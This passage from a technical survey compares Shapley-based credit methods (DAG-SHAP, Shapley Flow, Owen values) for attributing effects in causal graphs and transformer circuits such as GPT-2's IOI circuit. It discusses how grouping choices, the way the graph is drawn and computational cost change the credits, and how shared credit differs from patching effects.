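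| $A\times B$ | DAG-SHAP | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

By the time B→Y joins, A→B has already set B to its foreground value and B has passed that value on, so fixing the message on B→Y changes nothing. Adding an input X with $A=X$ moves all the credit to X→A and leaves 0 on the other three edges. In the IOI circuit, every edge from one head to another would get 0, and the edges leaving the input embeddings would share the whole change. The causes-first rules produced the same collapse for nodes.

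Topological orders still fail if edges keep their background values until they join, as in patching. Every edge then joins before the edges that would carry its effect further, so it changes the output only if it leads directly there. Edges into the output would get all the credit, and the connections between earlier heads would again get 0. The flow methods avoid both extremes by crediting an edge for changes that reach the output through later edges.

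The product row shows another problem with DAG-SHAP. A→Y gets twice as much as A→B, although neither message has any effect without the other. A→B comes before A→Y in two of the three topological orders because B→Y has to follow A→B. The later of the two messages completes the product and gets the credit. If the indirect route has $m$ edges because the signal passes through more relays, A→B gets only $2/(m+1)$. The flow methods give it 1 however long the route is.

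The remaining choice is between the two flow methods, which disagreed in the example with S, T and M because M combines several signals and then sends its value along several edges. Most heads and MLP blocks in a transformer do the same. How often and by how much the resulting credits differ in a trained network has to be measured, because it doesn't follow from either uniqueness theorem.

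## Owen values and credit for groups

The methods so far credit single nodes or edges. In the A, B and Y example, we could also credit A and B as a group. Guillermo Owen worked out how to do this in 1977. In his view, players who belong together should bargain with everyone else as one party and then divide what they win, as manufacturers might when they negotiate jointly with retailers. In machine learning, a group could be the pixels of one object or the attention heads in one layer.

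### Owen's formula and axioms

Suppose the analyst sorts the players into $m$ groups, with each player in exactly one group, and player $i$'s group has $g$ members. Let $w(k,n)=k!\,(n-k-1)!/n!$, the weight that the ordinary Shapley formula gives to a coalition of $k$ players in a game with $n$. Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya (2005), in *Owen coalitional value without additivity axiom*, give Owen's formula, which in this notation is

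$$\omega_i=\sum_{H}\sum_{K}w(|H|,m)\;w(|K|,g)\,\big[v(J\cup\{i\})-v(J)\big]$$

The first sum runs over every set $H$ of groups other than $i$'s own, and the second over every set $K$ of other members of $i$'s group. $J$ contains everyone who joined before $i$, namely all members of the groups in $H$ and the players in $K$. The first weight applies to whole groups, and the second to the members of $i$'s group. No coalition in the formula contains only part of a group other than $i$'s. The Owen value is therefore $i$'s average marginal contribution over the joining orders in which the members of each group join consecutively.

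One can also calculate the Owen value in two stages. First, each group acts as a single player, and the groups divide the output by ordinary Shapley values. Then the members of each group play a second game, in which the value of a subset is the share the group would have received if only that subset had taken part. The Shapley values of this second game are the Owen values. The credits in a group therefore add up to the group's Shapley value in the game between groups. He, Shan and Zhou (2025) attribute this result to the game theorist Eyal Winter in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*. If every player is alone in a group, or all players are in the same group, the Owen value equals the ordinary Shapley value.

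Owen proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies five axioms. Three of them are Shapley's own: efficiency, null player and linearity, here called additivity. The other two replace his symmetry axiom:

- Symmetry within groups: two members of the same group who add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit.
- Symmetry between groups: two groups that add the same amount to every coalition of other groups get the same total.

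Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya consider additivity beautiful mathematics but not a principle of fairness. They prove that both additivity and the null player axiom can be replaced by marginality, which requires a player's credit to depend only on what that player adds to each coalition. In another paper, He and colleagues instead weaken symmetry between groups, so that it applies only when the members of the two groups are useless without each other. They compensate with an axiom about changes to a game that should not affect the credits.

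The two symmetry axioms neither imply Shapley's original one nor follow from it. The ordinary Shapley value can give different totals to two groups that contribute equally. The Owen value can give different credits to two players who add the same amount to every coalition, if the players belong to different groups. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to rules of this kind, lists the Owen value as efficient but not symmetric.

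### A game with three players

Let three components a, b and c each be on or off. The output is 1 if a is on and at least one of b and c is on, and 0 otherwise. In each joining order, exactly one component raises the output from 0 to 1.

| Joining order | Player who adds 1 | Allowed if b and c form a group |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | b | yes |
| a, c, b | c | yes |
| b, a, c | a | no |
| b, c, a | a | yes |
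| c, a, b | a | no |
| c, b, a | a | yes |

The ordinary Shapley value averages over all six orders, so player a gets 2/3, and b and c get 1/6 each. Grouping b with c leaves four orders. Player a adds 1 in two of them and gets 1/2, while b and c get 1/4 each. Wiese (2010), in *Applied cooperative game theory*, obtains the same 1/4 for a grouped player in an example with the same marginal contributions.

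The two-stage calculation explains the change. The output needs both a and the group, so each gets 1/2. Within the group, either b or c alone would get the whole 1/2, so they split it equally. Without the group, b and c reduce each other's credit, because once one of them has joined, the other adds nothing. Grouping them raises their combined credit from 1/3 to 1/2.

If a is grouped with b instead, their group gets all the credit in the first stage, because a and b produce the full output with or without c. In the second stage, a gets 3/4 and b gets 1/4.

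| Groups | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| {a}, {b, c} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {a, b}, {c} | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

In the last row, c gets nothing, although b and c are interchangeable in the game itself. Only the choice of groups separates them.

Groups specify which components share credit as a unit, but not which way signals flow. Suppose a detects a repeated name and passes a signal to b and c, either of which can write the answer. Now suppose b and c both detect the repetition, and either can pass the signal to a, which writes the answer. Switching components off and letting the rest recompute gives the same game for both networks, so their Owen values are also the same. A rule that orders causes before effects would put a first in the first network and last in the second. Shapley Flow reduces to Owen values on a tree, but the direction comes from the tree's edges.

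### Nested groups and the number of evaluations

In 1989 Winter extended Owen's value to groups within groups. For example, pixels might form an ear, the ear and other parts a head, and the head and body a dog. The members of each group, at every level, must join one after another. As Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya explain, the symmetry axiom for groups now compares only groups that belong to all the same larger groups, such as two ears on the same head.

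Nesting reduces the number of marginal contributions to calculate because, for each player, distant groups join only as a whole. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight players. Players 1 and 2 form a pair, as do 3 and 4, and the two pairs form one large group. The other four players form a second large group with its own subdivisions. The calculation for player 1 considers only whether player 2, the pair of 3 and 4, and the second large group have each joined. This leaves 8 marginal contributions to calculate, compared with 128 for the ordinary Shapley value.

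The difference grows quickly with the number of players. With 50 features, there are $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, coalitions. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) divides the features into two groups of five subgroups, with five features in each subgroup, and gives the number of evaluations as $2^{2+5+5}=4{,}096$. Counting every coalition needed to compute the Owen values of all 50 features gives 9,724, which is still about a hundred billion times fewer than $2^{50}$.

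If every group splits into exactly two parts, the calculation has a simple recursive form. Let $T$ be a group that splits into $T_1$ and $T_2$, let $i$ be in $T_1$, and let $Q$ be the players outside $T$ who have already joined. Then

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,T_1)$$

One term covers the case where $T_2$ joins after $T_1$, and the other covers the case where it joins before. When the recursion reaches a group that it can't split further, the members share $v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)$ equally. Rashid and colleagues show that the number of evaluations grows roughly fourfold with each level of a balanced tree. A tree with $n$ players at the bottom has $\log_2 n$ levels, so the total grows with $n^2$ instead of $2^n$. An image of 224 by 224 pixels would still need billions of evaluations, so practical methods stop early and leave most groups undivided.

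Rashid and colleagues call this the "Owen approximation" of Shapley values, though they note that the two generally differ. With more computation, the estimate converges to the Owen values of the chosen hierarchy, so in the game above a's credit would converge to 1/2 rather than 2/3.

### Hierarchies for images

The standard hierarchical method in the SHAP software repeatedly halves an image into rectangles, which often cut across objects. ShapBPT and O-Shap, both from February 2026, are attempts to find better groups.

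ShapBPT builds its hierarchy from the image alone. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring regions with the lowest score. A pair's score is the squared colour range of the merged region times its area times the square root of its perimeter. The method then works down from the whole image, each time splitting the region with the most credit. Each split takes two evaluations of the model, and the method stops after a fixed number of evaluations.

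Rashid and colleagues ran seven tests, with 274 to 621 images each, on image classifiers, an object detector, a model of facial attributes and a system that finds defects in hazelnuts. Two measures tracked the model's output as the researchers added or removed the highest-ranked pixels first, and two measured overlap with a mask of the object. With budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations, ShapBPT generally did better than the rectangles and the other methods, although the rectangles did slightly better on one measure for a standard ResNet50 classifier. In a check on 100 images, merging regions without using colour reduced the best overlap score by 24.4%.

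Overlap with an object's mask is an imperfect measure because it favours methods that follow visible outlines, and because the model may have relied on the background. Rashid and colleagues therefore included an artificial model whose output is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible. ShapBPT beat the rectangular groups on this model too, at every evaluation budget. But each pixel adds a fixed amount to the output, so all hierarchies give the same credits when computed in full. The test shows that ShapBPT finds the object with fewer evaluations, but it cannot show whether its groups lead to better credits.

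In a user study, 20 graduate students each ranked four kinds of explanation for four images. They put ShapBPT first in 51% of the 80 rankings, GradCAM (which uses the model's gradients) in 33%, LIME (which uses fixed image segments) in 10% and the rectangles in 6%. Only ShapBPT's lead over the rectangles was significant at the usual 5% level. The students said they liked ShapBPT's clear, crisp maps, which suggests the maps are easy to read but isn't evidence that they describe the model correctly.

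O-Shap also uses the model to form its groups. It starts with regions enclosed by detected edges, then merges neighbours that receive similar scores when each is given to the model alone. This is meant to make the groups consistent, so that if the model detects a dog in a small region, it also detects one in the larger region around it. Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that their hierarchy has this property, but the proof assumes that a merged region's score is about the average of its parts' scores, which may not hold for a nonlinear model.

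The table compares O-Shap with SHAP and h-SHAP, an earlier hierarchical method. The tests used a ResNet50 classifier on ImageNet-S50, a set of photographs with object masks. Higher scores are better.

| Measure | SHAP | h-SHAP | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object (mIoU) | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
| Share of credit on the object (EBPG) | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Agreement with the bounding box | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
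| Seconds per image | 3.65 | 0.48 | 2.52 |

O-Shap had the best overlap but did worse than both on bounding boxes, and h-SHAP was about five times faster. Zhou and colleagues compare ways of segmenting the image mainly through example heatmaps, so the scores in the table don't isolate the effect of the groups.

Their argument for using Owen values also has a weak point. They claim that the null player axiom wrongly denies credit to a pixel whose neighbours make it redundant, but the axiom applies only to a player who adds nothing to any coalition. In the three-player game, b and c make each other redundant, yet both still get credit under the ordinary Shapley value.

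### Events and their features

An analyst has to look for groups in images, but some other data already come with groups. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (Sussek and Heindorf, April 2026) uses such data. Its models predict connections in networks that change over time, such as which Wikipedia page a user will edit next. The data are events, each of which links two nodes at a certain time and has its own features.

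The first method treats events as players and estimates their Shapley values. The second divides each event's credit among its features, its timestamp and its source node. Events in the Wikipedia data have 172 features, so each event has 174 players. With Owen values and one group per event, the credits within an event add up to the event's own Shapley value, which they generally would not if all the players were in one ungrouped game.

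Sussek and Heindorf follow the two stages to estimate the Owen values for one event. They sample 550 coalitions of the other events and combine them with sampled coalitions of the event's own features. For each feature coalition, they average how much the event adds across the 550 samples. This average estimates the event's Shapley value with only those features present and becomes the feature coalition's value in the second game. The number of model evaluations is roughly the product of the two sample sizes.

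They compared both methods with two older ones, TempME and TGNN-Explainer, on three real data sets and one artificial one. They mainly tested how well the model's prediction was preserved when they kept only the most important events or features. The feature method had the best average rank, 1.58, followed by the event method at 2.19, TempME at 2.92 and TGNN-Explainer at 3.31, though the older methods won some individual comparisons. Dividing credit among features took about 50 seconds per event, while explaining all events without their features took 1.8 seconds, so the researchers examined only the three most important events in each case.

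Their artificial data set provides stronger evidence, because they could check the explanation against the program. They trained a model called TGAT to predict the current time. TGAT receives only the time differences between events, which were always 1, so the task should have been impossible, yet the model predicted the time accurately. One event consistently received high credit, and the Owen values attributed most of this credit to the features of its source node, which were all zero.

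The code filled in missing neighbours with dummy events at time 0. The model normally gives these little attention, but this node had no earlier neighbours, so all its attention went to the dummies. Their distance from the present revealed the current time. The researchers used the event's total credit to decide where to look, and the division of that credit among the parts to find the fault.

### Three ways to group a transformer

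Attention heads could be grouped in several ways. The comparison below follows from Owen's definition. Its value function is the knock-out test from the IOI circuit, in which heads in the coalition compute normally from whatever reaches them and all other heads are fixed at their average output. The counts give the number of coalitions needed for an exact calculation on GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads in 12 layers.

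| Groups | What the grouping assumes | Coalitions without groups | Coalitions with groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads by layer | Heads that run in parallel belong together | $2\times10^{43}$ | 101 million |
| The 26 IOI heads by role | Heads with the same job belong together | 67 million | 19,200 |
| Query, key and value channels by head | Each head is one party with three parts | $10^{130}$ | $10^{46}$ |

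Grouping heads by layer doesn't require knowing what they do. Heads in the same layer can't read each other's output, so no group contains both ends of a relay. But heads in the same layer don't necessarily work together. Layer 10 contains both a Name Mover and a Negative Name Mover, which have opposing effects. The other two Name Movers are in layer 9, so heads that do the same job end up in different groups.

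The choice of groups affects the credits even when the network stays the same. In a simplified version of the circuit, let a be an S-Inhibition head in layer 8, and let b and c be the Name Movers 9.9 and 10.0, either of which can write the answer once a has sent its signal. Grouping by layer puts each head in its own group, and the Name Movers get 1/3 of the credit between them. Grouping by role puts the Name Movers together, and their combined credit rises to 1/2.

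Grouping heads by role, which may seem more natural, requires an analyst to find the circuit first, so the findings influence the credits that are supposed to test them. As an extreme example, suppose the output is 1 only if all 144 heads are on. The ordinary Shapley value gives each head 1/144, so the 26 heads in the IOI circuit get 18% of the credit. If those 26 heads are split into their seven classes and the remaining 118 form an eighth group, every group is equally necessary. Each group therefore gets 1/8, and the circuit's share rises to 87.5%. Someone who saw only these credits might take them as strong support for the circuit, although every head matters equally.

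Some of this comes from treating groups of different sizes alike. Game theorists have proposed versions of the Owen value that weight groups by their number of members, which would return the circuit's share to 18%. The circularity would remain, because the analyst would still have used the circuit to decide which heads to group. O-Shap has a milder form of the same problem, since it forms its groups from the scores of the model it explains.

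One reply is to fix the groups in advance, using only the architecture. This avoids circularity because the model's code determines which heads share a layer and which channels belong to a head, so nobody can adjust the groups to favour a particular circuit. But it doesn't guarantee sensible credits. If a and b were in one layer and c in the next, grouping by layer would give c nothing, even though c could replace b in every experiment. Naudot and colleagues advise analysts to state how they chose their groups and what question the groups are meant to answer. They also warn that when whole groups are the players, scores from different groupings are not directly comparable. The same caution applies to single heads, because b's credit in the three-player game changes from 1/6 to 1/4 when b and c form a group.

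The third grouping is the one best justified by the architecture, because a head's output depends on its three channels (queries, keys and values) together. As with events and their features, the credits of a head's channels add up to the head's Shapley value in the game between heads, provided that switching on all three channels has the same effect as switching on the head. If a head contributes only when all three are on, each channel gets a third of the head's credit.

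An exact calculation is impossible with 144 groups, so an analyst would have to sample joining orders by shuffling the heads and then the channels within each head. Nesting the heads within layers would reduce the count for an exact calculation from $10^{46}$ to about 3.7 billion. But this would bring back the assumption that layers act as groups, and the three channels would add up to a different total for each head.

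## How the drawing of a transformer's graph changes credit and cost

A causal graph of features can be wrong about the world, as when an analyst draws an arrow from education to age. A neural network's code fixes what it computes, but the same network has many correct graphs because the analyst chooses which intermediate values count as nodes. That choice changes the credits and the time it takes to compute them.

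### Choices that leave the network the same

The analyst must first decide how to draw the residual stream. With direct edges, every component sends its output separately to every later component. Bhaskar and colleagues need this version because they remove single edges, so each component receives a different mix of earlier outputs. They therefore keep a list of all earlier outputs and add up the right mix for each component, which takes more memory than keeping a running sum.

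The alternative is a chain of additions, with a node for the residual stream after each block. A component reads from one stream node and writes to the next, while a separate edge carries the old stream past it. Both versions compute the same numbers, but if each attention head is one node, GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges in the direct version and 336 in the chain.

An attention head can also be drawn with either one input or three. Bhaskar and colleagues, like Conmy and colleagues, give the queries, keys and values separate incoming edges, which raises the direct version of the graph to 32,491 edges. Separate edges show whether a signal changes where a head attends or what it copies.

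Token positions are harder to handle. Many automatic methods treat a head as one node for the whole prompt. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) give each head a separate node at each position. A node's query comes from its own position, while its keys and values can come from earlier ones. They found that ignoring positions distorts edge scores, because positive and negative scores at different positions can cancel, and because an edge with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

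To measure the cancellation, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the IOI task by gradient-based scores, once adding the signed scores across positions and once adding their absolute values. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% for lists made with the same method on different samples of the data. A similar comparison for the other distortion gave 17.5% and 3.6%.

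GPT-2's normalisation layers rescale the residual stream before each block of heads and each MLP, so the effect of one message depends on the size of all the others. The analyst can include this step in every head that reads the stream, or draw it as one node that feeds all 12 heads in the layer. Some analysts simplify the calculation by holding the scale fixed, but the graph then no longer computes the network's output, and any credits add up to the change in a different function's output.

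### Redrawing the graph above and below an edge

These choices would not matter if the credits were implementation invariant. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* defines implementation invariance as giving two models the same credits whenever their outputs agree for every input, even if they work differently inside. Singal and Michailidis claim this property for the recursive Shapley value and cite *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models* (Singal, Michailidis and Ng, 2021) for the formal propositions. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg claim it for Shapley Flow, but they explain it more narrowly, as meaning that knowing the model's computation graph does not change the credit upstream of the model.

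The game with components a, b and c shows why the narrower wording matters. A source X goes from 0 to 1, and a, b and c each copy it. The output Y is 1 if a is 1 and at least one of b and c is 1. The credits below follow from the definition of Shapley Flow, but none of these papers works through this example.

| Drawing | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| X feeds a, b and c, and Y reads all three | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
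| b and c first meet in a node M, which feeds Y | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| X feeds a directly, but reaches b and c through a relay G | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

All three graphs compute the same Y from X. Adding M does not change the credit of a, b or c. Adding G, which only copies X, moves a quarter of a's credit to b and c.

The depth-first rule explains the difference. When b receives its new value, the search carries the effect to the output before it updates a or c. The search records only the final change in Y, so it doesn't matter whether the effect passes through M. The six orders in which a, b and c can receive their values therefore remain, each with the same result.

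Adding G removes two of those orders. Once G has received its new value, the search must follow both of its outgoing edges before returning to X, so a can come before or after both b and c, but not between them. The four remaining orders are those of the Owen value with b and c as a group, so an analyst who adds G groups b and c, perhaps unintentionally.

In general, an analyst can redraw the part of the graph below a set of edges without changing the credit on those edges or any above them, if the same edges still enter the redrawn part and it responds to them in the same way. Redrawing the part above an edge may change the credit on that edge. The recursive Shapley value behaves the same way in this example, because its game at X has three players without G and two with it.

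The sources are the exception because nothing lies above them. If they stay the same, both flow methods give them the same credit in every correct drawing, which is why Suzy and Billy each got 1/2 in both graphs of the broken bottle. The claims of implementation invariance are therefore correct for a model's inputs but not for its internal components.

When DAG-SHAP is applied to a network's internal graph, even the inputs' credit can change with how the graph is drawn. Suppose $Y=S\times T$, where the sources S and T are almost always 0 in the background data and both change to 1. If each has a direct edge to Y, each gets 1/2 of the credit. If a relay is added between S and Y, there are three topological orders of the edges, and T completes the product in two of them, so S gets 1/3 and T gets 2/3.

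### The residual stream as a hidden group

The chain version of the residual stream has many relay nodes like G. Suppose a is in one layer and b and c are in the next. All three depend only on the embedding X and write to separate directions in the stream, which the output combines by the same rule as before.

With direct edges, X can reach a, b and c in any order, and their credits are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. In the chain, b and c both read from the stream node after a's layer. X's signal reaches that node along a single edge that bypasses a, so b and c form a group and the credits become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If a is in the later layer instead, the credits in the chain return to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

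The chain therefore treats all the layers after any given layer as a single group, an assumption that the direct version does not make. The difference grows with depth. GPT-2 small has 24 successive blocks, counting attention and MLP blocks separately. X's signal can reach them in $24!$, or about $6\times10^{23}$, orders along direct edges, but in only $2^{23}$, or about 8 million, along the chain.

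Neither way of drawing the graph is more correct. The chain matches how the code runs, and direct edges match how researchers usually describe circuits. Anyone comparing two heads' credits needs to know which graph produced them.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Some dependence on the graph is desirable. If two networks compute the same function by different circuits, a method for finding circuits should tell them apart. The rule for Y can be written in two ways:

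$$a\wedge(b\vee c)=(a\wedge b)\vee(a\wedge c)$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ now be separate sources. One network computes $M=b\vee c$, then $a\wedge M$. The other computes $P=a\wedge b$ and $Q=a\wedge c$, then $P\vee Q$.

Both networks compute the same function, so Shapley Flow gives their sources the same credits of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The credits on the internal edges differ because the circuits differ. In the network with M, all of a's credit is on the edge a→Y, and the edge M→Y has 1/3. In the other network, the edges a→P and a→Q have 1/3 each, and the edges P→Y and Q→Y have 1/2 each.

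The internal credits can also differ between two drawings of one network, as with the residual stream. A difference in edge credit is therefore evidence of a different mechanism only if the analyst has drawn both networks by the same rules. Applying the same rules is easy for two copies of GPT-2 with different weights, but harder for models with different architectures, since one may have a shared normalisation step or stream node that the other lacks.

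### The number of paths

Shapley Flow also becomes very expensive in a graph this dense. In a layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of the 12 heads or past all of them, which makes 13 possibilities. It can then go through the MLP or past it. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of paths by $13\times2=26$, and 12 layers give

$$26^{12}\approx9.5\times10^{16}$$

The chain has far fewer edges than the direct version but the same number of paths. More detailed graphs have many more paths. The last row below is for the 14-token prompt about Mary and John and includes all paths to the final position. The edge counts are for direct edges.

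| Nodes in GPT-2 small | Edges | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP blocks | 325 | 17 million |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 11,611 | $9.5\times10^{16}$ |
| The same, with separate queries, keys and values | 32,491 | $2.7\times10^{22}$ |
| The same, at each of 14 positions | about half a million | $10^{28}$ |

An ordinary depth-first search avoids this growth by never re-entering a node it has marked as visited. The pseudocode by Wang, Wiens and Lundberg doesn't mark nodes, because a node may have received a new value from another parent since the last visit. A single depth-first order therefore follows every path from source to output once.

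Sampling edge orders doesn't solve this, because it reduces the number of searches but not the time each one takes. At a billion paths per second, a single search through the graph of heads and MLP blocks would take about three years. A sample of 10,000 orders, as in the Shapley Flow experiments, would take 30,000 years.

If a message leaves the receiver's stored value unchanged, a program could skip everything downstream of that message, since nothing there would change as a result. This helps with features that take only a few values. In a transformer, it would mainly save work at positions before the first altered token, because from that token on almost every message changes at least slightly.

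Boundary consistency helps more in the early layers. A search for the credit of edges before a boundary can stop at the boundary and run the rest of the network as a black box. In the chain version, a search through the first four layers ends in $26^4$, or 456,976, ordinary forward passes through the remaining layers. This makes it feasible to compute credit for the Duplicate Token heads in layers 0 and 3, but not for the Name Movers in layers 9 and 10, because covering the first 11 layers takes $26^{11}$ passes.

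### The cost of the other methods

Methods that switch on one edge at a time need much less computation. DAG-SHAP samples orders of edges and runs one forward simulation for each edge, so the computation per order grows with the number of edges, not paths. Ordinary Shapley values with edges as players need the same amount. For the graph with 11,611 edges, the inequality that *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* uses in its error analysis implies that about 650 orders are enough for a 95% probability that every edge's estimate is off by at most a tenth of the range of possible marginal contributions. This takes 7.6 million forward passes, or about two hours at a thousand per second. An error of a tenth of the range is still large for most edges, because their true credit is probably close to 0.

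In the paper's scaling test, with 100 features and 200 edges, sampling 128 orders on 128 threads took 57.5 seconds. Two independent runs differed by 5.17% on average, and using 384 orders reduced the average difference to 3.71%.

The sampling procedure would need to change for a transformer. The paper's pseudocode shuffles all the edges and discards the order if it is not topological. GPT-2 small has a path of 25 edges, and a random shuffle has a $1/25!$ chance, about $6\times10^{-26}$, of putting those in the right order. Even in the 200-edge test, a shuffle would be valid only about once in $10^{24}$ attempts, so the program presumably generated its orders in another way. Building an order one edge at a time from those currently allowed always produces a topological order, but it makes some orders more likely than others, which changes the credits.

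The recursive Shapley value is at least as hard to compute as Shapley Flow. Evaluating its exact formula can take a number of steps exponential in the number of edges. Singal and Michailidis avoid the worst of this computation by sampling which sister edges are active, but their estimator still evaluates the output for every subset of the edges on each path to the edge in question.

Their timings fit this description. Estimating one edge took about 90 seconds in a graph with three layers of seven nodes, and seven hours with five layers. The two extra layers multiply the number of paths by 49 and the number of subsets by 4, so there are 196 times as many evaluations. The measured time rose about 280-fold, probably because each evaluation also covered a larger graph.

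For the edge from GPT-2 small's last MLP to the output, the same formula requires about $4\times10^{22}$ forward passes, even with one sample per path. Singal and Michailidis point out that one can sample the paths and subsets too, so each sample would take little compute. But one must then multiply the average over sampled paths by the number of paths, here about $5\times10^{16}$, which multiplies its error by the same factor. The estimate would be useless unless nearly all paths had almost exactly the same effect.

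### Fewer nodes, fewer edges or gradients

The simplest remedy is to use coarser nodes. If each attention block is a single node, GPT-2 small has about 17 million paths. Shapley Flow satisfies all its axioms on this graph but gives no credit to individual heads. An analyst could split one block at a time into its 12 heads, which raises the number of paths to 109 million. If the block keeps a single entry node, boundary consistency leaves all credits above it unchanged. Credits below it may change because the heads' outputs now arrive one after another instead of together.

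Haklay and colleagues group each prompt's token positions into spans that play the same role across prompts. In prompts such as "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the subject span can be "war" in one example and "Black Plague" in another. They sum the edge scores for each pair of spans, then average the sums over examples. Circuits found this way reproduced the model's answers with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored positions.

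The choice of spans mattered too. For a task that asks for a later year, people put the first two digits of the starting year in one span and the last two in another. A language model given only the prompts put all four digits in one span, and the smaller circuits found with its spans were less faithful. When it was also given the tokens that most affected the model under study, it separated the digits as people had. The method requires every example to have the same spans in the same order, so it doesn't suit text with a freer structure.

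Another remedy is to prune the graph first and divide credit only among the remaining edges. In CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits that keep at most 0.04% of the 3.88 million edges, or about 1,550. Pruning reduces the number of paths even faster than the number of edges, because a path disappears when it loses any one edge.

The removed edges always carry their background messages, so the credits on a pruned graph add up to the change in the circuit's output, not the full network's. If the circuit reproduces 90% of the full network's change, no edge gets credit for the remaining 10%, so efficiency fails for the original network. Every removed edge also gets 0, including edges that affect the output, although the dummy axiom justifies 0 only for edges that don't. As with groups based on a known circuit, the credits are not independent evidence for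 the circuit that determined the graph.

Gradient estimates keep the whole graph without computing each path separately. They multiply the change in the sender's output by the gradient of the network's output at the receiver. In a linear network this equals the product $\Delta_j\,a_{jk}\,T_k$, on which both flow methods agree, and one backward pass sums the effects of all paths. In a nonlinear network the estimate no longer guarantees efficiency or flow conservation. For example, $Y=a(b+c-bc)$ is a smooth version of the rule for a, b and c. With the gradient taken at the background, all three get 0, although Y rises from 0 to 1. With the gradient taken at the foreground, a gets 1 and the others get 0.

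## Where shared credit and patching effects disagree

The gradient estimates assign either 0 or 1 to a, while both flow methods assign it 2/3 when X feeds a, b and c directly. Switching on a alone leaves Y at 0, and switching off a alone lowers Y from 1 to 0. Each gradient predicts the result of a patch exactly, so the gap isn't an estimation error. It arises because the flow methods give a share of the total change while patching gives the effect of one intervention, and redrawing the graph doesn't remove that difference.

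### What a patching score measures

For an edge $e$ from component $u$ to component $v$, Haklay and colleagues define the indirect effect as

$$M(x\mid e=e_{x'})-M(x)$$

Here $M$ measures the behaviour, for example as a logit difference, and patching changes the message on the edge from its value on the clean prompt $x$ to its value on the altered prompt $x'$. If the edge supports the behaviour, the result is negative. The examples below reverse the sign, so that a drop in $M$ counts as a positive effect and can be compared with a share.

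Testing every edge of GPT-2 small this way takes more than 32,000 runs per pair of prompts. Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects at once:

$$g(e)=(z_u^*-z_u)^\top\,\nabla_v M(x)$$

The vectors $z_u$ and $z_u^*$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and altered prompts, and $\nabla_v M(x)$ is the gradient of the measure with respect to the input of $v$. This takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, as Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*.

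The estimate assumes that the network responds to the whole patch in proportion to how it responds to a tiny one. This fails when a component is saturated. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, the gradient with respect to its query is close to 0, even if the full patch would move the attention elsewhere. For messages between token positions, Haklay and colleagues avoid part of this error by recomputing the head's output exactly with one altered query, key or value, and using the gradient only from that output onward.

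The integrated-gradients version, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed in 2024, averages the gradient over $m$ points between the two prompts:

$$g_{\text{IG}}(e)=(z_u^*-z_u)^\top\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v M\!\left(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\right)$$

In this formula, $x$ and $x'$ are the prompts' token embeddings, because there is no point halfway between two words. The average includes points where a saturated component still responds.

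Path patching measures the effect of a whole path, as a path-specific effect does. Computing a path-specific effect means starting from the background run and switching one path on. Circuit researchers often start from the clean run and switch one path off instead, which can give a very different number.

### A product with three answers

Singal and Michailidis illustrate the problem with a source $X_1$, a copy $X_2=X_1$, and the output $Y=X_1X_2$. When $X_1$ goes from 0 to 1, so does $Y$. The source affects the output both directly and through the copy.

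| Measurement | Direct path | Path through $X_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on this path alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch off this path alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley Flow | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Switching on one path alone tests whether it is sufficient by itself. Neither path is, because the output is $1\times0=0$ with only the direct path on, which leaves $X_2$ at its background value, and $0\times1=0$ with only the other path on.

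Switching off only one path tests what the working system would lose without it. Switching off either path sets one factor to 0, which makes the output 0, so both paths are necessary.

Shapley Flow divides the change between the paths, and each path gets 1/2 because it completes the product in one of the two orders. The recursive Shapley value gives the same result. No single patch in this example changes the output by 1/2.

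The zeros in the table's top row are natural direct and indirect effects. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) defines both for any model, linear or not. The natural direct effect is the change in the output when the source changes but the intermediate variable keeps its original value. The natural indirect effect is the change in the output when the source stays the same but the intermediate variable takes the value it would have had if the source had changed.

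Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin. Suppose one patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is 0, because without treatment the patient takes no aspirin for it to work with. Its controlled direct effect, for which an experimenter fixes the aspirin level, is 0 without aspirin and positive with it. Likewise, in the product, the direct path's patching effect is 0 when $X_2$ is fixed at 0 and 1 when $X_2$ is fixed at 1.

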